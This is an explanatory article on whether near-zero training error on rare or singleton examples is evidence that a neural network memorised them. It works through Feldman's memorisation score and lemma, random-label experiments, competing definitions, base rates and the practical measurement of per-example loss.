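# Near-zero training error on rare examples as evidence of memorisation

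## Training error, rare examples and the meanings of "memorised"

Loosely speaking, a machine learning model has memorised a training example when it gets that example right only because it trained on it. Privacy researchers care about memorisation because a model can leak what it has memorised, and people who study generalisation care because large neural networks seem to memorise a great deal and still predict well on new data. Researchers usually infer memorisation from training error. When a model makes almost no error on a rare example from its training data, they conclude that it memorised the example. That conclusion also depends on how well the model would have done on the example without training on it, which training error doesn't measure. The word "memorised" also has several meanings, and one of them makes the conclusion true by definition.

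### One small classifier

Suppose someone wants a program that labels photographs "bird", "dog" or "aeroplane". They collect and label 1,200 photographs, set 200 aside, and use the other 1,000 as the training set. The program is a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

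Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. (Networks that predict a quantity instead of a label often train on squared error.) Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field's definitions, describe the whole procedure as a search for the parameters that give the smallest total loss over the training set. For the 1,000 photographs that is:

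$$\min_{\theta} \; \big[\, L(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + L(f_\theta(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(f_\theta(x_{1000}), y_{1000}) \,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. In practice the computer makes many full passes, called epochs, through the training set and changes the parameters slightly after each small batch.

Training error is how wrong a model is on the data it trained on. For a classifier, it is the share of training examples the model labels incorrectly. Loss and error can differ. If a network gives "bird" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a penguin, its error on that photograph is zero but its loss is 0.51, and more training can lower the loss without changing the error. A network fits an example when it reaches near-zero training error on it, whatever the reason. A network interpolates when it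 fits every example in the training set.

The 200 photographs put aside are held-out data, which stand in for new photographs. If the trained network labels all 1,000 training photographs correctly and gets 24 of the 200 wrong, its training error is 0%, its held-out error is 12%, and the difference of 12 percentage points is the generalisation gap.

A gap between training and held-out error does not by itself show overfitting, which means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. Showing overfitting requires a comparison, such as between two points in training. Suppose a network has a training error of 4% and a held-out error of 15% after 20 epochs, and 0% and 12% after 60. The gap has grown by a point and the network now interpolates, but it has become better at classifying new photographs. If the held-out error had instead risen to 19%, the network would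 have overfitted.

### Singletons and the long tail

Of the 1,000 training photographs, 400 show birds. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a class like this as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of examples similar enough that learning one example helps with the others. For birds, these might be different species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky.

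| Kind of bird photograph | Number of kinds | Photographs of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songbird on a branch, close up | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Duck on water | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Gull against the sky | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Owl at night | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Kinds with two photographs | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Kinds with one photograph (a penguin on ice, a kingfisher on a branch and so on) | 44 | 1 | 44 |

A singleton is an example, feature or subpopulation that occurs exactly once in the training data. The 44 singletons here are nearly three quarters of the kinds and 11% of the bird photographs. They form a long tail, which is a set of many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman gives a larger example of 50,000 draws from 50,000 possible items whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the draws are items that turn up only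 once. Some items never turn up, though new data may well contain them.

Rare examples can be atypical or mislabelled. The penguin is atypical because its label is correct but its subpopulation is rare. Suppose the person labelling the photographs also mistakenly labelled one picture of a dog "aeroplane". That picture is rare too, since no other training example pairs such an image with that label, but it is mislabelled and a network learns nothing useful from it.

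Human categories don't determine which examples are rare for a network. Feldman remarks that subpopulations need not match categories a human could name, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. The set has only one photograph of a kingfisher, but the network may not treat it as rare, because 180 other photographs also show a small bird on a branch, close up.

### The random-label experiments

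Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), presented at a conference in 2017. They used two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used with the original labels. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", an example given in the republished version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021).

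The results below are for Inception-family networks trained without the usual techniques for discouraging complicated fits. Accuracy is the share of labels the network predicts correctly, and on the randomised training sets a correct prediction is one that matches the random label.

| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
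| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the images themselves. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every picture, then a different shuffle to each picture, and finally replaced the pictures with pure noise, and the networks still fitted the training set. (Their term for the gap between training and test error is "generalization error", a name that Usynin and colleagues give to the error on new data itself. Readers moving between papers have to watch for this.)

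The experiment addressed the theory of generalisation. If a measure of a network's complexity is the same for true and random labels, it cannot explain why only the network trained on true labels does well on new images. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about memory was that the networks have enough capacity "for memorizing the entire data set".

When labels are random, no rule connects them to the images, so the other 49,999 images don't help predict any one image's label. A network that reliably gets it right must have taken the label from that image's own entry in the training set. Zero training error is therefore very good evidence of memorisation in this setting, which is probably how it became a common meaning of "memorised". But this inference depends on the labels being random. Training accuracy is 100% in both of the first two rows of the table, and only test accuracy distinguishes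 the network that learned something about images from the one that could not have.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) was already using "memorisation" loosely, for whatever networks do when they train on noise, and acknowledged that neither it nor Zhang and colleagues formally defined the term. Its experiments trained a small network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run or incorrectly in nearly every run, as one would expect if some images follow shared patterns and others don't. On noise, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. The paper concluded that networks do not just memorise real data, which is a reason not to stretch the term further.

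In another survey, *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that many works use "memorization" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". One example they give is "exact memorization", defined as how often a language model's top guess for the next piece of text is right, which they note is simply accuracy.

The narrower usage, tied to random labels, is still current. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) call memorisation complete when a network reaches 100% training accuracy on such labels. They trained 20 networks on one random labelling of CIFAR-10. The networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed with growing confidence on new ones, which is consistent with the networks having learned no common rule. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)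 uses accuracy on random labels as a measure of memorisation. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a "memorization error" on the randomly labelled part of a training set, separate from the error on the part that follows a rule.

### Competing definitions

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) collects the definitions of memorisation in use. Five of them matter here. (A sixth, prediction from spurious correlations, concerns features that merely happen to accompany a label.) The kingfisher shows how much they differ. Suppose 100 networks train on all 1,000 photographs, each from a different random start, and all 100 label the kingfisher "bird". Another 100 train on the 999 photographs without it, and 97 of those also label it "bird".

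| Definition of "memorised" | The kingfisher photograph |
|---|---|
| Zero training error | Memorised |
| Zero training error on a random label | Not memorised, since the label is true |
| Training error below the best achievable error | No verdict on a single photograph |
| Reconstruction from other training samples | No verdict, since the classifier puts out labels and not pictures |
| Failure to predict the label once the example is removed | Not memorised, since 97 of 100 networks still get it right |

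To illustrate the third definition, suppose 5% of all photographs are so blurred that "bird" and "aeroplane" are equally likely. Even a perfect predictor would get 2.5% of new photographs wrong. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. A network with 0% training error on a large sample from this population is below the Bayes error, so it must have learned some labels that nobody could have worked out from the image. This inference is sound for the training set as a whole, but it doesn't identify which photographs had those labels.

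The main disagreement is between the definitions in the first and last rows. Both apply to any labelled example, and they give opposite answers for the kingfisher. They also disagree across whole datasets. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that standard training typically fits 95–100% of the training data, so nearly everything is memorised by the first definition. When they estimated the effect of removing training images from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 images (about 36%) passed their threshold for significant memorisation.

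The two definitions can rank networks differently. On CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues found that networks deeper than about 20 layers all reach roughly 100% accuracy on images they trained on, while their accuracy on left-out images keeps rising with depth. These networks memorise equally if memorisation means fitting the training images, but the deeper ones memorise slightly less on average if it means the gap between accuracy on images when they are trained on and when they are left out.

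### The memorisation score

The last definition comes from Feldman, who turned it into a number. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that the model gives it the correct label when the example is in the training data, minus that probability when the example is left out:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

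Here $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is that set without example $i$, $A$ is the training procedure, and $h$ is a model it produces. The probabilities are needed because training involves chance, for instance in the starting parameters and the order of the photographs, so two runs on the same data give different models. "Correct" means matching the training label $y_i$, even if that label is wrong.

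For the kingfisher the score is 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03. If all 100 networks trained on the penguin label it "bird", and only 12 of 100 trained without it do, the penguin scores 0.88. The dog with the label "aeroplane" might score 0.99. Atypical and mislabelled examples can both score high, so a high score does not show which kind an example is. A high score does not imply harm either. Feldman argues that memorising some rare examples lowers the error on new data. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5, while Feldman and Zhang used 0.25. Scores below zero are possible but unusual.

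From here on, "memorised" means that an example has a high memorisation score, and "fitted" means only that the model has near-zero training error on it.

The score measures whether a correct prediction depends on the example, not whether the model stores it. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, stores every training photograph and gives a new one the label of the most similar stored photograph. Yet a typical songbird would score about zero, because if its photograph were removed, the closest match would be another songbird. Dependence is relevant to judging whether a model needed a rare example to get it right, but someone worried about what an attacker could extract from the model might well want a different definition.

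The same comparison works for text, where there may be no label to predict. Researchers compare loss, or the share of words and word fragments predicted correctly, with and without a given passage in the training data, and call the difference counterfactual memorisation. In both settings, the comparison requires retraining without the example, many times if the estimate is to be steady. Much of the literature therefore replaces the score with a proxy, a quantity that takes less computation to measure, and training error takes the least.

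## Why near-zero error on a rare example suggests memorisation

Written out in full, the inference from training error to memorisation runs as follows.

- Premise: the model makes almost no error on a rare example from its training data.
- Premise: models trained in the same way on the rest of the data would get that example wrong.
- Conclusion: the model memorised the example.

People who infer memorisation from near-zero error on a rare example usually state only that the model fits the example well. They also assume that the model could not have predicted the answer from the rest of its training data, but they leave this unsaid because the word "rare" seems to imply that nothing else in the data resembles the example, so the model must have learned the answer from the example itself. This assumption is often true, but a good fit cannot confirm it.

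Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, for instance, study a linear model that fits its training data exactly when the labels contain no noise, and they write that "such interpolator memorizes all training data". In Feldman's sense it memorises only some of the data. Each example combines a few features out of a very large number, and its label is a weighted sum of those features. Some features are common and others turn up once. Of all the weights that fit the data, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares, which means a weight of exactly zero for any feature that never occurs. So if someone deletes the only example with a certain rare feature and retrains, the new prediction leaves that feature out and is wrong. If someone deletes an example made up of common features, the other examples still pin down the weights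 and the prediction hardly changes. The original model fitted both examples exactly. (Zhou and colleagues use "memorize" to mean "fit", and their theorems don't depend on the word.)

Feldman and Zhang state the missing premise, which is that if a network can't work out an example's label from the other examples, it can fit that example only by memorising the label. The conclusion then follows by arithmetic.

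### Feldman's lemma

Write the memorisation score as $p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}$, the probability of a correct label with the example in the training set minus the probability without it. The training error on the example is $1 - p_{\text{in}}$ and the held-out error is $1 - p_{\text{out}}$. Since $p_{\text{in}} = p_{\text{out}} + \mathrm{mem}$,

$$1 - p_{\text{in}} \;=\; 1 - (p_{\text{out}} + \mathrm{mem}) \;=\; (1 - p_{\text{out}}) - \mathrm{mem}$$

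Training error equals held-out error minus memorisation score (Lemma 4.3 in Feldman's paper). This only rearranges the definition of memorisation score, so it holds for any network, any data and any example, however rare.

When the training error is zero, the score equals the held-out error, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Zero training error therefore rules out only a negative score. A high training error is more informative because it limits how high the score can be. Held-out error can't exceed 1, so an example that the model gets wrong in 30% of training runs has a score of at most 0.7. A model must therefore fit an example to memorise it strongly, but fitting it doesn't imply any memorisation.

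The table below applies the lemma to four photographs from the bird, dog and aeroplane classifier. The held-out accuracies are invented for illustration. Estimating real ones requires retraining the classifier or using some substitute for retraining.

| Photograph | Training error | Held-out accuracy | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: a songbird on a branch, one of 180 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
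| Rare but regular: the only heron, standing in water | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Atypical: the only ostrich, seen from behind | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mislabelled: a dog with the label "aeroplane" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Training error does not distinguish these photographs. Three of the four are rare, and inferring memorisation from near-zero error would be correct for the ostrich and the dog but wrong for the heron. There is only one heron, but 90 photographs of ducks on water are enough for most networks to classify it correctly without training on it. Its memorisation score of 0.20 is below both the 0.25 and 0.5 thresholds.

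*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) skips the calculation for mislabelled examples and counts each one as memorised if the network predicts its wrong label. This is safe for the dog, since networks trained on the other photographs would nearly always answer "dog". It is less safe when the mistake is easy to make. If the labeller mistook a distant gull for an aeroplane, networks that never trained on the picture may make the same mistake, perhaps 40% of the time, and the score drops to 0.6. It would drop further if the labeller had made that mistake on many gulls, because networks would also learn it from the other mislabelled pictures.

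### The same identity for losses

For text and generated images, researchers can use a loss-based score, which is the average held-out loss on an example minus the average training loss on it. The training loss therefore equals the held-out loss minus the score, so when the training loss is close to zero, the score is close to the held-out loss.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a difference between held-out loss and training loss for diffusion models, which generate images. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the average log-probability that a language model gives to the second half of a passage, given the first half, with and without the passage in the training data. Cross-entropy loss is the negative of that log-probability, so this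 comparison also gives held-out loss minus training loss. *TRAP* (2026) describes the comparison using probabilities rather than their logarithms, and calls models trained without the sample the "cleanest reference".

These versions can give different results from the memorisation score and from each other. Suppose networks trained without a certain photograph of an owl give "bird" a probability of 0.6, and networks trained with it give 0.99. All of them label the owl correctly, so its memorisation score is zero, but the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.01, so the loss-based score is 0.50. Loss also has no upper limit, so a loss-based score has no natural counterpart to Feldman's threshold of 0.5.

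A passage whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gets the same log-based score as one whose probability rises from one in a hundred to certainty. But a model would almost never write out the first passage. Requiring a near-zero training loss excludes the first passage, which is a good reason to report the training loss along with the score.

### How much the fit adds as evidence

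Usually a researcher knows that the model fits a rare example but doesn't know the held-out error, and so has to estimate how likely it is that the model memorised the example.

To keep the sum simple, call a rare example hard if the model would get it wrong without training on it, and easy otherwise. Let $h$ be the share of rare examples that are hard (this $h$ has nothing to do with the $h$ that stood for a trained model earlier), and let $f$ be the chance that the model fits a hard example once it trains on it. Assume that it fits all the easy ones. The model then fits and memorises a share $hf$ of the rare examples, and fits another share $1-h$ without needing to memorise them. So

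$$P(\text{memorised} \mid \text{fitted}) = \frac{hf}{(1-h) + hf}$$

If 50 of 100 rare examples are hard, a model that fits all 100 ($f = 1$) has memorised the 50 hard ones, so the probability that an example it fits was memorised is 0.5. A model that fits all 50 easy examples but only a fifth of the hard ones ($f = 0.2$) has memorised 10 of the 60 it fits, so the probability is about 0.17.

| Share of rare examples that are hard | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 |
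|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| h = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| h = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the column for $f = 1$, the answer is always $h$, the base rate. A model that fits its whole training set would have fitted the example whether it was easy or hard, so the low loss is not evidence of either. In the other columns, the answer is below $h$. A model that does worse on hard examples is more likely to have a low loss on an easy one, so the low loss is evidence that the example was easy.

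A good fit never makes it more likely that an example was hard, provided the model fits easy examples at least as often as hard ones. If $h = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and the model fits every easy example, seeing a good fit lowers the probability that the example was hard from 0.5 to 0.17. It raises the probability of memorisation from 0.10 to 0.17, because it rules out the possibility that the example was hard and the model failed to learn it. The inference therefore depends almost entirely on $h$, the probability the researcher gave to a rare example being hard before looking at the loss.

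Real base rates vary a lot between datasets. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of ImageNet's training images have a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. They found that memorisation plays a much smaller role on MNIST, whose handwritten digits include many similar images in each class. Networks usually fit MNIST very well too, so a near-perfect fit can occur with very different amounts of memorisation. These findings are for whole datasets, and $h$ should be higher among rare examples, though how much higher depends on how rare is defined.

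The value of $f$ also varies, and it is easy to misjudge. Failing to fit 50,000 random labels doesn't show that a network has a low $f$, because it may still fit the smaller number of hard examples in ordinary data. When Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with random labels, it failed to fit them once they turned on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With weight decay and the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy but only 77.36% test accuracy. It must therefore have fitted roughly 11,000 training images that it would have got wrong if it hadn't trained on them.

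A better check is to plant a modest number of wrong labels among the right ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports such an experiment on ImageNet with 10% label noise. A penalty meant to suppress memorisation lowered the network's accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on the intact labels stayed high. Strong weight decay pushed accuracy on the wrong labels close to zero. If a network that fits almost none of the wrong labels fits an example, it could very probably have predicted that example's label without memorising it. The share of planted labels that a network fits is a rough estimate of $f$. It is probably an underestimate for atypical examples, because their labels don't contradict those of their neighbours.

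Language models trained on a lot of text can also have a very low $f$. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on web text with duplicates removed, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of 64-token passages. Models with very small training sets completed every training passage exactly. As the training set grew, the share they completed fell until it almost matched the share for passages outside the training data. By then, nearly all the training passages that a model completed were ones it could have completed without training on them.

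### Random labels and random strings

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about $h$ by building data that nobody could predict. If $h = 1$, the formula gives a probability of 1 for any value of $f$ above zero, so fitting an example proves that the model memorised it.

Random labels come very close to this. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained without a given image would match that image's random label one time in ten on average, whatever it answered. The networks fitted all the labels, so by the lemma the average memorisation score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which we can calculate without retraining any networks. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a training accuracy of 95.20% on random labels, the average score is about 0.95.

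Feldman has a more general version of this argument. Suppose that, given everything else in the training set, the most likely label for an example has probability $q$. A model trained without the example can't match the label more often than that, so on average

$$\mathrm{mem} \;\ge\; (1 - q) - \text{training error}$$

With ten equally likely labels and zero training error, the bound is 0.9. If the rest of the data already makes a photograph's label 95% certain, the bound is only 0.05, so fitting that photograph is almost no evidence of memorisation.

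These are averages, and individual images can differ. If networks trained without a certain image always classify it as a dog, and its random label happens to be "dog", its score is near zero. About one random label in ten on CIFAR-10 could match in this way, so even with random labels, a perfect fit doesn't quite prove that a network memorised a particular image.

Long random strings remove most of that luck. Morris and colleagues also trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Choosing one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits. A model that never trained on a string averages a loss of at least 7.6 per token (the natural logarithm of 2,048) and has a negligible chance of guessing all 64 tokens. If a trained model has near-zero loss on the string, it must have stored nearly all of the 704 bits.

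The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 35,000 complete strings. With many more strings than that, the model cannot reach near-zero loss on all of them, and $f$ falls. But because no string is predictable, the model must still have memorised any string it does fit.

### Rarity as a substitute for unpredictability

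Labels in ordinary data aren't assigned at random, so the argument has to use rarity as a proxy for unpredictability. Feldman gives several reasons why a model might be unable to predict a label. The label may be noisy, the other examples may be consistent with too many different rules, or there may be a simple rule that the learning algorithm can't find with its available computing power. Rarity makes some of these more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them. Feldman's theory assumes that a significant fraction of unseen subpopulations are unpredictable. This assumption about the data and the algorithm is plausible for many datasets, but someone who uses it to show that a model memorised a particular example is assuming most of what they want to show.

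Morris and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training passage that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. The answer looks as arbitrary as a random string, and it might well occur only once in the training data. But a model that could do the multiplication would have a low loss on the passage even if it had never trained on it.

Tiwari and colleagues took 1,000 passages that each appear exactly once in the Pile, a large text collection, and classed around 40% as statistically common, meaning that the model also gives the passage's ending a fairly high probability after unrelated beginnings. Taken at face value, this puts $h$ at no more than about 0.6 for such passages. The figure is rough, because it depends on a threshold and they did not retrain models without these passages. In a smaller experiment where they did retrain, on 50 passages, their measure had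 a correlation of 0.71 with the log-based memorisation score. The measure would also class the 31-digit answer in the powers-of-two case as memorised even if the model had calculated it, because those digits are very improbable after any other question.

Text can also be less rare than it seems. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When they used a stricter filter that also removed text sharing shorter runs of tokens with the passages, the new models completed only about 1%.

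The drop from 40% to 1% suggests that most of the surviving completions came from near copies and partial overlaps. It is also good evidence for the usual inference from near-zero error to memorisation, at least where the test is exact completion of 25 tokens, because models could almost never produce the text once the near copies were gone. The stricter filter probably also removed some text that would have taught a general pattern, so 1% may be a little low.

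Near copies are also the basis of an objection to the memorisation score. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that the score really measures generalisation, meaning how well a model can predict an example from the rest of the data. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of an ostrich and nothing else like them, a network trained without one still gets it right because of the other. Both photographs therefore have low scores, even if a network trained on both memorised them. The paper's own measure is how accurately an extra output layer can learn to predict an arbitrary label attached to each training image. On CIFAR-100, this measure had a correlation of only 0.08 with the memorisation score.

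The low correlation is less damaging than it sounds, because the extra layer detects whether the network's internal representation contains enough information to tell images apart, and a network could have that information without needing it to label the image. The point about pairs is correct, since removing both ostriches would reveal a dependence that removing only one hides. This problem doesn't arise for an example with no near copies, but a search for exact duplicates would miss the pair and count each ostrich as occurring only once.

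## Measuring the loss of one example and checking that it is rare

To infer that a network memorised the ostrich photograph, we first need to show that the network makes almost no error on it and that the training set contains nothing else like it. We can't tell the error on one photograph from an ordinary training log, because the log averages over many. Searching for exact copies of the image file isn't enough to show that the training set contains nothing similar, as the pair of ostriches showed.

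### Recording the loss

The training loss of an example is the loss of one fixed network on that example. To record it:

1. Save the network's weights at a chosen point, normally the end of training, and stop updating them.
2. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout (the disabling of random parts of the network during training). Also turn off augmentation, meaning the random crops, flips and colour changes that training applies to each photograph.
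3. Run every training example through the network, and store its loss, the probability on its label and the predicted label under a fixed identifier. Training shuffles the data, so an example's position in a batch doesn't identify it.
4. Train more networks on the same data from different random seeds, and repeat.

The share of these networks that get the label right estimates $p_{\text{in}}$, the first half of the memorisation score. The estimate is imprecise with only a few networks. If ten out of ten label the ostrich correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to 3%.

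A network trained only on random crops may never have processed the whole photograph, so it makes sense to report the loss on a standard crop or the average over many random ones. A language model's loss on a passage depends on the text before it, so researchers should measure it with the same preceding text as in training, or state what replaced that text.

### Why the training log shows a different number

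Training software usually logs a running average of the loss over each epoch, computing the loss on each batch just before updating the weights on that batch. The average therefore combines losses from many slightly different versions of the network, most of them worse than the final one.

An average loss can also hide a high loss on one example. If the mean loss over 1,000 photographs is 0.005, each may have a loss of 0.005, or 999 may have almost none while the photograph of the ostrich has a loss of 5, which means the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.7%. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with ten images that each appear once has this problem because they report only average losses.

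Language models often train on each piece of text only once, in which case the training log shows the loss on text the model has not yet trained on. This is much closer to a held-out loss than to a training loss. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) instead re-evaluates the final model on all the training batches, in their original order. In one experiment, a model with 610 million parameters trained with a learning rate (the size of each update) that dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The logged loss kept falling after the drop, but on re-evaluation the final model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop.

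An example's loss also depends on how recently the model trained on it. Bergsma and colleagues note that a final model performs about as well on forgotten early batches as on text it has never seen. Rare examples are probably more prone to this forgetting than common ones, because training on similar examples reinforces a common pattern, while a rare example is reinforced only when the model trains on it again. Image classifiers train for many epochs, so they return to each example sooner, but its loss still fluctuates. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, tracked the loss of individual ImageNet photographs and point out that a network may learn an example in one epoch and unlearn it in the next. The loss at a single checkpoint may be unusually low or high, so it is worth recording it at the last few checkpoints, even if the full loss curve isn't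 needed.

Batch normalisation and label smoothing also change the measured loss. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the loss on the ostrich photograph depends on which other photographs share its batch. In evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training, which removes this dependence. With small batches the two losses can differ considerably.

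Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label below 100% and raises the targets for the others. With three labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets for a photograph of a bird are 93.3% for "bird" and 3.3% for each of the other labels. A network that hits these targets has a smoothed loss of 0.29, which is the lowest possible, so a logged loss that never goes below 0.29 may be consistent with a perfect fit. The ordinary cross-entropy of the same network on the same photograph is 0.07. Researchers who trained with smoothing should therefore recompute the loss without it, and also leave out any penalty on large weights that the software added.

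### What counts as near zero

A single network's error on one label is either 0 or 1, so it can be "near zero" only when averaged over seeds. Squared error depends on the units. If a network's prediction of a bird's weight is off by 20 grams, the squared error is 400 in grams and 0.0004 in kilograms. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the weights in the dataset removes the units and shows how much better the network does than always guessing the average.

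Cross-entropy converts directly into a probability, $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$. For text, the average loss per token has to be multiplied by the number of tokens first, which makes a large difference:

| Loss per label or token | Probability of that label or token | Probability of a whole 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | about 1 in 70 billion |

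A loss of 0.1 is a good fit for a photograph. For a 50-token passage, an average loss of 0.1 per token means that a model sampling from its own probabilities would produce the passage less than 1% of the time. The same model might still reproduce the passage perfectly if it always picked the most likely token, because any token with a loss below 0.69 has a probability above one half and so must be the most likely. A threshold for "near zero" should therefore be stated together with the method used to generate text.

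How low a loss can go without memorisation depends on the data. Suppose labellers swap "bird" and "aeroplane" at random on 5% of photographs. A model that has learned everything about birds and aeroplanes but no individual labels does best by putting 0.95 on the true answer and 0.05 on the other. Its average loss is then

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 3.00 \approx 0.20$$

Like the Bayes error, this is a lower bound on the average loss for new photographs. A network can get well below it on a large training set only by learning individual labels. If two identical photographs carry different labels, the training loss has a lower bound too, because no network can average less than 0.69 on that pair.

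Zhou and colleagues also show what happens to rare examples in their linear model when the labels contain random error. Suppose three examples contain only the common feature A, and their labels are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. No single weight fits all three, and the best one, 2.1, leaves some error. A fourth example contains A and a rare feature R that occurs nowhere else, and its label is 5.0. The model sets the weight of R to 2.9 and fits this example exactly. If noise had pushed the label up to 5.3, the weight would be 3.2 and the fit would still be exact. So the loss on the example with the rare feature must be zero, even when the loss on the whole training set is above zero. In this model an exact fit follows from the example's rarity, so it is not evidence that the label is right.

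The loss on unseen text has a floor because much of the text is unpredictable. If a passage contains five random digits, a model that has never trained on it can't average a loss below 2.3 per digit. But if the other 45 tokens are predictable, with a loss of 0.02 each, the average over the passage is only about 0.25, even though the model predicts the digits no better than chance. A test of whether the model memorised the digits should therefore measure the loss on them alone.

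### What has to appear only once

Almost every photograph or long passage of text is unique if only exact copies count as repeats. By that test, the 180 close-ups of songbirds are all singletons. To be meaningful, "appears once" has to refer to a subpopulation or a feature.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of $N$ subpopulations. To draw a photograph, first pick a subpopulation $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, then pick a photograph from that subpopulation's own distribution $M_i$:

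$$M(x) = \alpha_1 M_1(x) + \alpha_2 M_2(x) + \dots + \alpha_N M_N(x)$$

In the basic version, the subpopulations don't overlap, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation.

This grouping is useful only if it matches how the learning algorithm behaves. The exact pixels of a training photograph will almost certainly never appear again, so a network's answer on that photograph has practically no effect on its error on new data. Feldman points out that one could alter any algorithm to get all its training examples wrong, or all of them right, without much changing its error on new data. Fitting an example affects accuracy on other examples only if the prediction carries over to them.

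Feldman's coupling condition states how far it has to carry over. Take an example $x$ from a subpopulation that occurs $\ell$ times in the training set, and a random new member $x'$ of the same subpopulation. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\text{predictions on } x,\ \text{predictions on } x'\big) \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_\ell$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of labels. The predictions vary because training is random, and for $x'$ also because the new member is random. The condition requires nothing if $\lambda_1 = 0$, and if $\lambda_1 = 1$ it requires a network to treat every member of the subpopulation exactly like the one it trained on.

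The nearest-neighbour method gives the clearest case. Suppose any two penguin photographs are more similar to each other than either is to a photograph of anything else. If the training set contains one penguin photograph, it is the closest match for every new penguin, so all of them get its label and $\lambda_1 = 1$. Feldman proves a similar result for certain linear classifiers when the data has many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. The argument extends to deep networks by analogy, since they behave partly like nearest-neighbour methods and partly like linear classifiers.

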